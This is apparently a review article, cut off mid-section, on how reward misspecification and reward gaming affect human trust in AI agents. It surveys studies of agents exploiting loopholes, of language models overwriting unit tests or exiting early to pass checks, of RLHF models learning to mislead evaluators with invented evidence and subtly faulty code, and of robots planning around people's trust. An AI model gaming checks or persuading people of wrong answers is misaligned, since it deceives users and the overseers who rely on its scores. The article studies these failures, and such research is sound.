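# How reward misspecification and gaming affect human trust in AI agents

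## Reward, gaming and calibrated trust

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by scoring its actions. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions like the well-scored ones become more likely. Somebody has to decide what the reward measures. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward an agent trains on and what the people concerned want. Reward gaming, also called "reward hacking" or "specification gaming", means scoring well on a reward or a check without doing what its designers meant it to measure. Both affect trust because people who hand work to an agent seldom watch all of it, and what they do see is often a score.

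### How a reward trains an agent

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulators, one of which modelled an epidemic. On each simulated day the agent received test results, but not the true number of infections, and then tightened, loosened or kept the social distancing rules. Its reward combined the number of infections with the severity of the rules. Training adjusted the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, to collect as much reward as possible. The agent had no other guidance on what good government in an epidemic looks like.

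The reward used in training left out political cost. Larger models learned to impose restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But restrictions without visible infections are politically costly, and the researchers' fuller measure of success counted that cost. The reward an agent trains on is called the proxy reward, and the one people care about is the true reward. Even careful designers may use a proxy. For example, the designers of a recommender system might want to maximise users' well-being but can only measure clicks and watch time.

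*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) writes the mismatch as a gap:

Δ(s, a) = R_proxy(s, a) − R_true(s, a)

Here s is the situation and a is the action the agent takes in it. The paper defines reward hacking as cases where the proxy is far above the true reward. A large gap does no damage in a situation the agent never reaches, so the paper also averages the gap over the situations and actions that the policy visits. Training pushes the policy towards situations and actions that the proxy scores highly, and some of these score highly only because the proxy overestimates the true reward.

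### Wrong weights, loopholes and mistaken feedback

A reward may contain the right goals but weight them wrongly. Suppose a city wants short commutes and also gentle acceleration, to save fuel. If the reward gives acceleration too little weight, an agent that controls cars will shorten commutes by using more fuel. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards, four of which were wrong only in their weights. As they enlarged the model, the true reward dropped for five of the nine, but for only one of those four, which penalized lane changes too little. Training length also mattered. In an Atari game whose reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training at first raised both the faulty reward and the true one, then lowered the true one. Anyone who had watched only the early part of that run would have had good reason to trust the agent.

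Small errors in how a reward function weights goals can also do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to a final one. The final goal gives a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in a common state, so its average reward is low. If the proxy reward for staying at the intermediate goal is even M/20, staying is the better policy, and the agent never moves on.

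A loophole is a different fault, in which the reward lets the agent score without doing the task at all. In the classic case, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and so had included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to their reappearance. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

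Language models now do similar things in more serious settings. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists models that overwrite unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) or end a program early so that it registers as a pass. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, adds a less visible form, in which a model skimps on qualities that nobody measures. It also cites a benchmark with exploit rates of 0.6% for one DeepSeek model and 13.9% for a sibling with more reinforcement learning, though both models come from a single family. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for what a model learns to exploit in training, and "specification gaming" for exploiting a flawed task description in use. Users see only the behaviour in use and usually cannot tell where it came from, so the word "gaming" can cover both.

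The remaining fault is mistaken feedback. When nobody can write the goal as a formula, developers can ask people to rate outputs, train a second model to predict the ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward then includes both the raters' mistakes and the predictor's errors about their ratings. Pan and colleagues describe an Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) in which an agent trained against a fixed predictor ended with a high predicted score and a low actual one.

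The mistake can also be in what a person believes about the agent. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) describes users as choosing a reward that they believe will produce the behaviour they expect when the agent maximises it. If they are wrong about what the agent can do, or cannot reason far enough ahead about the consequences, the best policy for their reward will surprise them. The paper therefore calls a reward misspecified when the resulting policy fails to meet the user's expectations. Misspecification in this sense is closely related to trust, which also depends on what a person expects of an agent.

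### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most later work takes its vocabulary from Lee and See's (2004) review *Trust in automation*, which was written with autopilots and plant controllers in mind. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behavior, such as switching on the autopilot or leaving its work unchecked. A person's beliefs about the machine shape their trust, and trust shapes their intention to rely on it, but whether they act on that intention depends on circumstances. For example, an operator may trust a controller fully but have no time to engage it.

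The word "goals" is important in this definition because an agent can collect its proxy reward very dependably, as the boat did, without helping its user at all.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capabilities, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of them. In one of their cases of overtrust, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In a case of distrust, paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Lee and See also describe trust with poor resolution, which barely changes even when capability differs greatly, and trust with low specificity, where a person has the same confidence in the whole system although some functions deserve more than others.

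An agent that games its reward may be able to do the task and still take an easier route to a high score, so trust has to match how well the agent serves the person's goals in the situation at hand, rather than how capable it is. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) found no single definition of appropriate trust in the field.

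In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) argued that people at work trust others based on their perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Researchers have since applied this model to machines. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone get results in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles which that person finds acceptable. Each can be high while the others are low, and a perceived lack of any one of them can undermine trust.

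Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022) separated failures of ability, integrity and benevolence in an experiment reported in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*. Participants lent money to a partner, either a person or a robot, who ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes and could share the earnings. In the ability condition, the experimenters had the runner bump into buildings. In the integrity condition, the runner performed normally but sent back less than it had promised. In the benevolence condition, it mostly collected red boxes, which paid only the runner. The lender got the same amount back in every condition, so only the apparent reason for that amount differed.

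For machines, Lee and See translate the three grounds into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They note that automation has no intentions of its own, but it embodies its designers' intentions and people readily read motives into it. This matters for gaming because a gaming agent is often skilled. A user who discovers the gaming may see it as a competence violation, caused by inability, or as an integrity violation, caused by dishonesty or disregard for rules.

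### Measuring an attitude and measuring an act

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts measures of trust into self-report, behavioural and physiological. Self-report measures include questionnaires and single ratings, which many experiments collect with a slider. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) also discusses handsets on which people rate their trust continuously during a drive. Behavioural measures include whether people accept advice, how often they agree with the system, how long they take to decide and what they delegate. Alarcon and colleagues used both a self-report measure, a 17-item questionnaire on ability, benevolence and integrity, and a behavioural one, the amount from $1 to $13 that each participant chose to lend.

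In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answer a question, see the AI's answer, make a final decision, and then report their trust. Reliance is how often people who first disagreed with the AI switch to its answer. Accepting a wrong answer counts as over-reliance and rejecting a right one as under-reliance.

Stated trust and actual reliance are less closely related than one might expect. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed correlations between the two across people and found them quite low on average. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a moderate correlation (r = 0.425), so stated trust accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how far people followed the AI. Even that figure seems unreliable, because the paper also reports negative correlations, from −0.17 to −0.35, within its separate explanation conditions.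 The gap is widest in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), where participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials.

Trust and reliance can differ partly because reliance has other causes. Lee and See name workload, time pressure and self-confidence, since people who doubt their own skill rely on a machine they would otherwise leave alone. Availability also matters. A student in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) thought AI was terrible at maths but used it anyway because nobody else was there at two in the morning. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved people's calibration but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. A user who keeps accepting a gaming agent's work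 therefore may not trust it, and a drop in trust ratings does not guarantee that users will check the work more.

### Faults that show and faults that do not

A hypothetical coding agent receives 100 tasks, each with an automatic check. It completes 70 tasks and passes the check on all of them, but it also passes the check on 25 tasks it didn't complete. A user who sees only the check results expects the agent to complete the next task with probability 0.95. The actual completion rate is 0.70, so the user is overconfident by 0.25.

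The user has reasoned correctly from bad evidence. Another thousand tasks at the same rates would leave the estimate at 0.95 and make the user more confident in it. Inspecting the work would help, because if the user picks ten passed tasks at random and checks them properly, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 4 percent. This assumes that the user can tell sound work from work that only passes, which is a large assumption when the work is difficult.

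Further training can make passing the check a less reliable sign that the agent completed the task. If an earlier version of the agent had passed 80 checks and completed 75 tasks, the user's expectation would rise from 0.80 to 0.95 after an update that made the agent worse. Pan and colleagues often found this pattern, with proxy reward rising and true reward falling, as they gave their agents more capacity. Overtrust also tends to last because people monitor automation less once they trust it highly. Lee and See note that trust may then keep growing even if faults occasionally occur.

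The same fault can lower or raise people's trust in an agent, depending on whether they can see it. Someone watching the CoastRunners boat sees it burning and going in circles, and should trust it less. Someone who sees only the scores will probably trust the same policy more, because its scores, which are 20 percent higher than those of human players, misleadingly suggest that it races well.

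## How trust changes when an agent weighs goals differently from its user

Wrong weights are the easiest kind of misspecification to study, because an experimenter can set them to any value and then ask people how much they trust the agent. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, did this with a simulated search mission. A soldier searches a series of sites, some of which hold an armed threat. Before each one, a robot advises the soldier either to send in an armoured vehicle first or to enter directly, and the soldier makes the final choice. The vehicle protects the soldier but takes time to deploy.

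The soldier and the robot share two goals, saving health and saving time, and can differ only in how they weigh them. Bhat and colleagues treat neither set of weights as correct, and they call a robot aligned when its weights match the soldier's. But the soldier's trust depends on the soldier's own goals, so a robot with different weights has a misspecified reward from the soldier's point of view.

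### From weights to advice

The reward at each site is a weighted sum of two costs:

R = −w_h · h − w_c · c

Here h is the health cost, c is the time cost, and w_h and w_c are their weights, which add up to 1. In the simulation, meeting a threat without armour has a health cost of 10, deploying the armour has a time cost of 10, and all other costs are zero.

Suppose the chance of a threat at a site is q. Entering without armour costs 10 · w_h · q on average, while armour costs 10 · (1 − w_h) for certain. Armour is therefore the better choice when

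q > (1 − w_h) / w_h

A soldier with a health weight of 0.8 should use armour whenever the chance of a threat is above 0.25. A robot with a health weight of 0.3 would recommend armour only if the chance exceeded 2.33, which is impossible, so it never does. The two can therefore reach opposite conclusions even with the same goals and the same facts about a site.

### Trust as a tally of good and bad advice

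The model of trust comes from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. They represent a person's trust at any moment by a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, α and β, work like tallies of good and bad experiences, and the model's prediction of trust is the distribution's mean:

t = α / (α + β)

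Each success adds a fixed amount to α and each failure adds a fixed amount to β, so the model describes a person with four numbers: the starting values of α and β and the two amounts added.

Guo and Yang chose this form because it fits three earlier findings: trust depends on its level a moment earlier, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes with experience. The arithmetic produces this stability. If someone starts with α = 6 and β = 4, and the steps are 1 for a success and 2 for a failure, an immediate failure lowers their trust from 0.60 to 0.50. After a long history that brought them to α = 60 and β = 40, the same failure would lower it only from 0.60 to 0.59. In the long run, trust depends only on the success rate and the two step sizes. With these steps, a robot must succeed 75 percent of the time to keep trust at 0.60.

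Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked through 100 trials with simulated surveillance drones. Its typical error in predicting trust was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. It made these predictions with help from each person's own trust ratings, receiving the first ten and then one more every ten trials.

A drone in that study succeeded if it correctly judged whether an image contained a threat. Advice that trades one goal against another has no such clear right answer. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) therefore counted a recommendation as a success if following it would have earned more reward at the house being searched than doing the opposite. They had 45 people search 100 houses each and rate their trust after every one. Trust tended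 to rise after successful recommendations and fall after unsuccessful ones. The model's typical error was 0.127.

The rule fits some people better than others. Both datasets included "oscillators", whose trust swung too fast to predict easily, and "disbelievers", who reported low trust throughout. In the 2022 study, the disbelievers had lower expectations of automation from the start, so the robot's advice was probably not the only reason for their low trust.

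The 2024 model scores the advice on what actually happened, using the soldier's weights even when the robot used different ones to produce it. The soldier learns on leaving a site whether it held a threat, and can then work out how well each choice would have turned out. Advice counts as a success if following it would have turned out at least as well as the alternative, whether or not the soldier did so.

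### Ten sites worked through

In this example, a soldier has a health weight of 0.8 and trust that starts at α = 6 and β = 4, with steps of 1 and 2 as before. Under the soldier's weights, using armour carries a penalty of 2 at every site, entering a threatened site without it carries a penalty of 8, and entering a quiet site without it carries no penalty. One robot has a health weight of 0.3 and never recommends armour. The other is aligned, with a health weight of 0.8. For simplicity, neither robot plans beyond the current site, and each has information only on the overall share of sites with threats, which is 0.7 in one mission and 0.4 in another. Both shares are above 0.25, so the aligned robot always recommends armour.

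| Threats in ten sites | Robot | Successes | Failures | Final α | Final β | Final trust | Cost to the soldier of following all the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Misaligned, never armour | 3 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 0.33 | 56 |
| 7 | Aligned, always armour | 7 | 3 | 13 | 10 | 0.57 | 20 |
| 4 | Misaligned, never armour | 6 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 0.50 | 32 |
| 4 | Aligned, always armour | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 0.38 | 20 |

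With seven threats, the misaligned robot loses far more trust than the aligned one. With four threats, trust in the aligned robot ends lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.50 for the misaligned one, even though the soldier would have lost 20 by following the aligned robot's advice and 32 by following the misaligned robot's.

The reversal happens because the model bases trust on how often advice turned out wrong, regardless of how serious each mistake was. Needless armour carries a penalty of 2 and a missing vehicle a penalty of 8, but each counts as one failure. A cautious robot makes many minor mistakes, and the soldier sees all of them. When three or four in ten sites have threats, the robot that gives better advice ends up less trusted, which is a case of undertrust.

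### Planning around a person's trust

Trust also affects what the soldier does with the next piece of advice. In the model, the chance that the soldier accepts is

P(accept) = t + (1 − t) · p

where p is the chance that the soldier would have picked the same action unaided. The better an action looks by the soldier's own weights, the higher p is. Take the end of the seven-threat mission, with the simulation's setting for how reliably people pick the better option. The soldier accepts the misaligned robot's advice to go in unprotected with a probability of about 0.35, nearly all of which comes from trust. The soldier accepts the aligned robot's advice to use armour with a probability of about 0.99, mostly because armour was the soldier's own choice anyway. A high rate of agreement can therefore come from shared preferences rather than from trust.

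The robot uses this formula when it plans. Bhat and colleagues describe the mission as a trust-aware Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices by listing the possible states, the available actions, the rewards, and the chances of moving from one state to another. Here the state is the soldier's trust and the action is the robot's advice. The robot picks the advice with the highest expected total reward, counting rewards at later sites for less than the reward at this one. Trust affects whether the soldier will follow later advice, so the best plan may sacrifice some reward now to keep that trust.

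In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot arm also planned around trust, moving easy objects first and turning to harder ones when trust was high. Such planning can become manipulation. According to *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), this happened in the simulations in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) unless the robot's reward included a term for gaining trust. Bhat and colleagues say their own acceptance formula removes the problem as long as the robot's weights match the person's, but this claim doesn't cover a misaligned robot.

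A robot can also learn the soldier's weights from the soldier's choices through inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a spread of possible health weights and, after each choice, raises the probability of the weights that made that choice likely. At a trust of 0.9, the model gives the soldier at least a 90 percent chance of accepting whatever their weights are, so an acceptance provides almost no information about them. Refusals are much more informative, but a very trusting user seldom refuses. A misaligned robot would therefore learn slowly from users who trust it too much, even though they most need it to change.

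### Simulated missions

Bhat and colleagues first ran the model with simulated soldiers, whose starting values and steps they drew from the 2022 study. They programmed these soldiers to update their trust by the rule, so the results show what the rule implies and are not separate evidence about people.

When each site had a 0.7 chance of a threat, trust fell very low if the soldier gave most weight to health and the robot gave most weight to time. Trust also fell when these priorities were reversed. At a 0.3 chance, the mismatch did much less harm, and trust stayed high because going in without armour usually worked out, whatever the reason for recommending it. A user in a low-risk environment could therefore come to trust a robot whose weights would be harmful in a dangerous one.

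Matching weights did not guarantee trust either. When soldier and robot were both extremely averse to risk, trust was generally very low. The researchers' explanation is that, as in the ten-site example, the robot maximises the expected reward but the soldier judges the actual reward. They suggest that a robot might do better not to align fully with very cautious people. That could raise trust, but in the four-threat mission above it would do so by giving the soldier worse advice.

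The simulation also compared a robot that learned and adopted the soldier's weights with one whose health weight stayed at 0.5. When soldiers put less than half the weight on health, trust stayed high with both robots. When they put more than half on health, the fixed robot's risky advice lowered trust, while the adaptive robot kept it. For a soldier with a health weight of 0.7, the fixed robot lost more trust as threats became more common.

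### The experiment with 24 students

Next, 24 students at the University of Michigan played the soldier in a three-dimensional game. Each completed three 40-site missions, with 25 minutes for each. Threats were present at 23 of the 40 sites, which is high risk by the simulation's standard. An unprotected encounter with a threat removed 5 health points, and deploying the armoured vehicle took about 15 seconds. After each site, the mission clock stopped while the students rated their trust on a slider from 0 to 100, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

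Every student worked with three versions of the robot, in an order that the researchers varied, and nobody learned which version was in use:

- The non-learner assumed that the student had the same weights as the robot.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the student's weights and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but still planned its advice with its own.
- The adaptive learner estimated the student's weights and planned its advice with them.

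The robots had no prior information about the students' priorities. The adaptive learner began by treating every health weight as equally likely. In their 2023 report on the same design, Bhat and colleagues explain that they set the other robots' weights from the same flat distribution.

| Average result | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
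| Average trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Sites where the student did as advised (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (7-point scale) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Workload | 38 | 40 | 31 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The differences between versions were statistically significant on every measure except team performance, which combined the health and time left at the end according to the priorities each student had stated beforehand. Final trust in the adaptive robot was almost twice as high as in the others. Estimating the student's weights made hardly any difference when the robot still based its advice on its own weights.

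The 2023 report, which covers 12 engineering students, found the same ordering. It should not count as an independent replication, because the researchers said they were still collecting data, so those 12 students may be among the 24.

### Did trust follow agreement or results?

Trust nearly doubled, but performance did not change significantly. Bhat and colleagues suggest this was because the students did not need the robot much. The screen showed the chance of a threat and the usual search time with and without armour, which normally gave the students enough information to decide. They therefore made similar choices with all three robots. The adaptive robot learned to recommend those choices, and the researchers think the resulting agreement raised trust and reduced the workload.

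Trust may have depended on how often the robot recommended what the student was going to do anyway. This interpretation is supported by students' feeling that they had performed better with the adaptive robot, although their measured performance was not significantly better.

The figures also fit a more favourable reading. The students may have judged each piece of advice by how it would have turned out, as in the model, and overruled the bad advice. Team performance reflects what the students did, so advice they ignored could not lower it. The non-learner disagreed with them at about 12 sites in 40, and the adaptive robot at about 4. If the advice at those 12 sites was worse by the students' priorities, they were right to trust the non-learner less, even though ignoring its advice did them little harm.

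The experiment cannot settle this, because adaptation probably raised agreement and improved the advice at the same time. A better test would use a robot that copied the students' mistakes, since it would agree with them often but advise them badly. The adaptive robot may already copy mistakes to some extent, because its learning method treats every choice as evidence about weights and cannot distinguish a student who exaggerates the danger from one who cares a lot about health. The null result for performance is also only weak evidence that performance stayed the same. The average score was almost six points higher with the adaptive learner than with the non-learner, but scores varied so widely between students that a sample of 24 could easily miss a real improvement of that size.

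In theory, an algorithm can also help a person more when its ranking differs from their preferences. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) proves this for an algorithm that ranks items for a person who then makes the final pick. Swapping two items that are worthless to the person can leave them better off than a ranking that matches their preferences exactly, though demoting the item they value most leaves them worse off. When only one item has any value, the best ranking puts that item first and all the others in reverse order. Someone who compared this ranking with their own preferences might well conclude that the algorithm had misunderstood them and trust it less, even though the ranking served them best.

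### When the robot starts with a good guess

In the experiment above, the fixed robots began from ignorance. A companion paper by the same team, Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, adds an experiment in which they did not. The researchers used data from an earlier study to estimate how people like their participants usually weigh health against time. The estimate leaned towards health. They then ran the same three versions of the robot with 30 new students, starting from that estimate. (The paper's other experiment is the one with 24 students already described, with the same figures.)

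This time adaptation did not help. Final trust was 0.81 for the non-learner and 0.76 for each of the other versions, not a significant difference. Students followed the robot's advice at about 36 of the 40 sites with every version. The non-learner's weights were already close to those of most students, so the adaptive robot had little to correct.

The only significant difference was that students intended to rely on the adaptive robot less than on the non-learner, with averages of 3.7 and 4.3 on the 7-point scale. The researchers had not expected this and suggest that even small adjustments made the robot harder to predict. The result may be due to chance, since it is one unexpected finding among many measures. It is also another case in which reliance, measured here as an intention, did not change along with trust.

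Comparing the two experiments suggests that a good initial estimate raises trust more than adaptation does. Final trust in the non-learner was 0.33 when it started without the estimate and 0.81 when it started with it. The adaptive robot reached 0.64 when it started without the estimate. One explanation, under the Beta model, is that early failures still count against the robot after it has corrected its weights. Performance with the non-learner was also higher in the experiment with the good estimate (61 against 46), which is some evidence against the idea that the advice made no difference to results. However, different students took part in the two experiments, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

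### Misjudging a person's attitude to risk

People who give goals the same weights can still differ in how they feel about uncertainty. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, give the example that people tend to choose a certain $100 over an 80 percent chance of $130, even though the gamble is worth $104 on average. In the paper's user studies, a robot that allowed for such attitudes to risk predicted people's choices better than one that assumed roughly rational behaviour, and worked with them more safely and efficiently.

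In a short paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang studied what happens when a robot allows for its partner's attitude to risk but misjudges it. They trained one robot to work with partners who avoid risk and another to work with partners who seek it. Then they paired each robot with both kinds of partner, giving two matched and two mismatched combinations. They analyzed data from 38 participants, each of whom played seven games in which human and robot pursued a target together at some risk.

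Mismatched teams earned less reward and completed fewer tasks, both in simulation and with real people. Their games also took longer. Participants rated a mismatched robot as less trustworthy, and their trust in it declined over time. Mismatched teams took more risks when the human was risk-averse and fewer when the human was risk-seeking, so the robot moved the team away from the level of risk its partner preferred. The paper gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

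Here trust and results fell together, unlike in the search missions, so this evidence cannot show whether people reacted to the mismatch itself or to losing. The two probably fell together because a robot in a joint pursuit acts for itself. A student who disliked the search robot's advice could ignore it without penalty, but nobody can overrule a robot partner that has already moved.

The study also did not test participants' real attitudes to risk, which Smith and Zhang could not measure directly. Instead, they told participants to expect either a high chance of a large penalty or a low chance of a small one, and excluded eight people who did not behave accordingly. In effect, the participants held different beliefs about the odds, and a robot that does not share a person's beliefs may affect trust differently from one that does not share their attitude to risk. *Risk-Sensitive Theory of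 Mind* describes a possible remedy, an agent that infers its partner's attitude to risk as they work together. It coordinated better than an agent that assumed a rational partner, though this was shown only in simulation.

### Different weights and exploited loopholes

The search experiments had 24 and 30 participants, all students at one university. They chose between two actions and balanced two goals, and most people lean towards health in such a task. Bhat and colleagues point out that advice is harder to judge with more than two actions, because there is no single alternative to compare it with. The weights may also change with the situation. *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) reports that a robot whose weights varied with circumstances led to more trust and better team performance than one with constant weights, but again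 only in simulation.

A more important limit for the study of gaming is that none of these robots exploited a loophole. They pursued both of the user's goals but gave them different weights, and the students could easily see the consequences. After each search, a screen showed them the robot's advice, their own choice, whether there had been a threat, and how long the search had taken. Guo and Yang say one limitation of their model is that it assumes people learn at once whether the robot succeeded.

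The same rule predicts a very different level of trust when the soldier lacks that information. Suppose the soldier in the seven-threat mission saw only the time taken and learned of the injuries afterwards. Entering without armour always saves time, so all ten of the misaligned robot's recommendations would look like successes. Trust would rise from 0.60 to 0.80, whereas the soldier who saw everything ended at 0.33, even though following the advice would have harmed both soldiers equally.

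## When human approval is the reward

Formulas set the rewards for the robots in the search missions. In RLHF, a language model's reward depends on people's judgements. People can only judge an answer by what they believe about it, so a wrong answer that looks right gets the same reward as a correct one. Training can therefore raise the reward by making answers more correct or by making wrong answers more convincing.

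### How approval can rise without accuracy

Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and evaluators approve 90 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. They approve 65 percent of all answers, and 69 percent of the approved answers are right. Further training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that evaluators approve 64 percent of them. Overall approval rises to 77 percent, but only 58 percent of the approved answers are right.

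The model could also have reached 77 percent approval by answering 74 percent of the questions correctly, if its wrong answers had stayed as easy to spot as before.

| | Answers that are right | Wrong answers that evaluators approve | Overall approval | Approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 65% | 69% |
| After training, more convincing | 50% | 64% | 77% | 58% |
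| After training, more correct | 74% | 40% | 77% | 86% |

If one model earns approval by becoming more accurate and another earns just as much by becoming more persuasive, a developer who looks only at approval cannot tell them apart. The reward does not favour the more accurate model, so training will tend towards whichever behaviour is easier to learn. The persuasive model can mislead users in the same way if they judge it by how often its answers seem right.

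### A test with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF has this effect on real evaluators. They chose two tasks whose correct answers they could establish independently. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average).

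For the reading task, the researchers tried two training rewards. One came from a model that predicted how people would judge such arguments, and the other from a model of general preferences based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two language models' answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a predictor, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. People in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, with an average of 2.4 simple tests each.

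Next, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
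|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward specific to the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy hardly improved. The last column gives the evaluators' false positive rate, which rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on APPS. To keep the comparison fair, this rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, evaluators judged wrongly more than half the time, which is worse than guessing.

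The evaluators remained careful. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540 for the original's) and wrote slightly more tests. In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing, while the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model also argued more consistently for one answer. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on running tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program earned more trust than the original's, even though it passed only 26.8 percent of the official tests, compared with 58.3 percent. It passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the original's program was so clearly organised that its mistake was easy to find.

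Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it did with the other rewards. But human approval rose only slightly or even fell, so a model can become more accurate without gaining much trust. In the reading task, this training rewarded right answers without improving the explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

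### Was the training realistic?

The study describes its training as standard practice, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in its code. In the reading task, the program cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that in about 86 to 88 percent of cases they lacked enough information to answer the questions. The models that supplied the reward never received the passages. The trained model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and its reward could hardly depend on being correct, so it had almost nothing to learn except how to argue persuasively.

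Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the general reward, using full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1, that could process them. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed at about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing. When they gave the newer model the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell, which was their criterion for reward hacking. That criterion is strict, because a rising reward with flat accuracy can also mean that a model has become more convincing without becoming more correct.

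The original researchers replied in a second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passages to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. The critics answered that the original paper never mentions this choice.

The human evaluators did have the passages, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. The rise in false positives is therefore still good evidence that these particular models misled people, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models. The programming result is less affected. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the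 effect. However, the reward in that task came from two easy tests used in place of human approval.

The two reading experiments suggest that approval is a safer reward when the evaluator can check the answer. Answering correctly was an effective way to earn a high score when the evaluator had the full passage, but when the evaluator didn't, the model mainly learned to give answers that sounded correct.

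### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Evaluators often cannot see what they would need to check. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when the evaluator sees only part of what an agent did. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and rates the work by how good they expect it to be given that belief. Ordinary RLHF then favours the policy whose work looks best to the evaluator.

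For any policy, let J be the average true value of its work and J_obs the average value that the evaluator would estimate. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the work, counting cases without overestimation as zero, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

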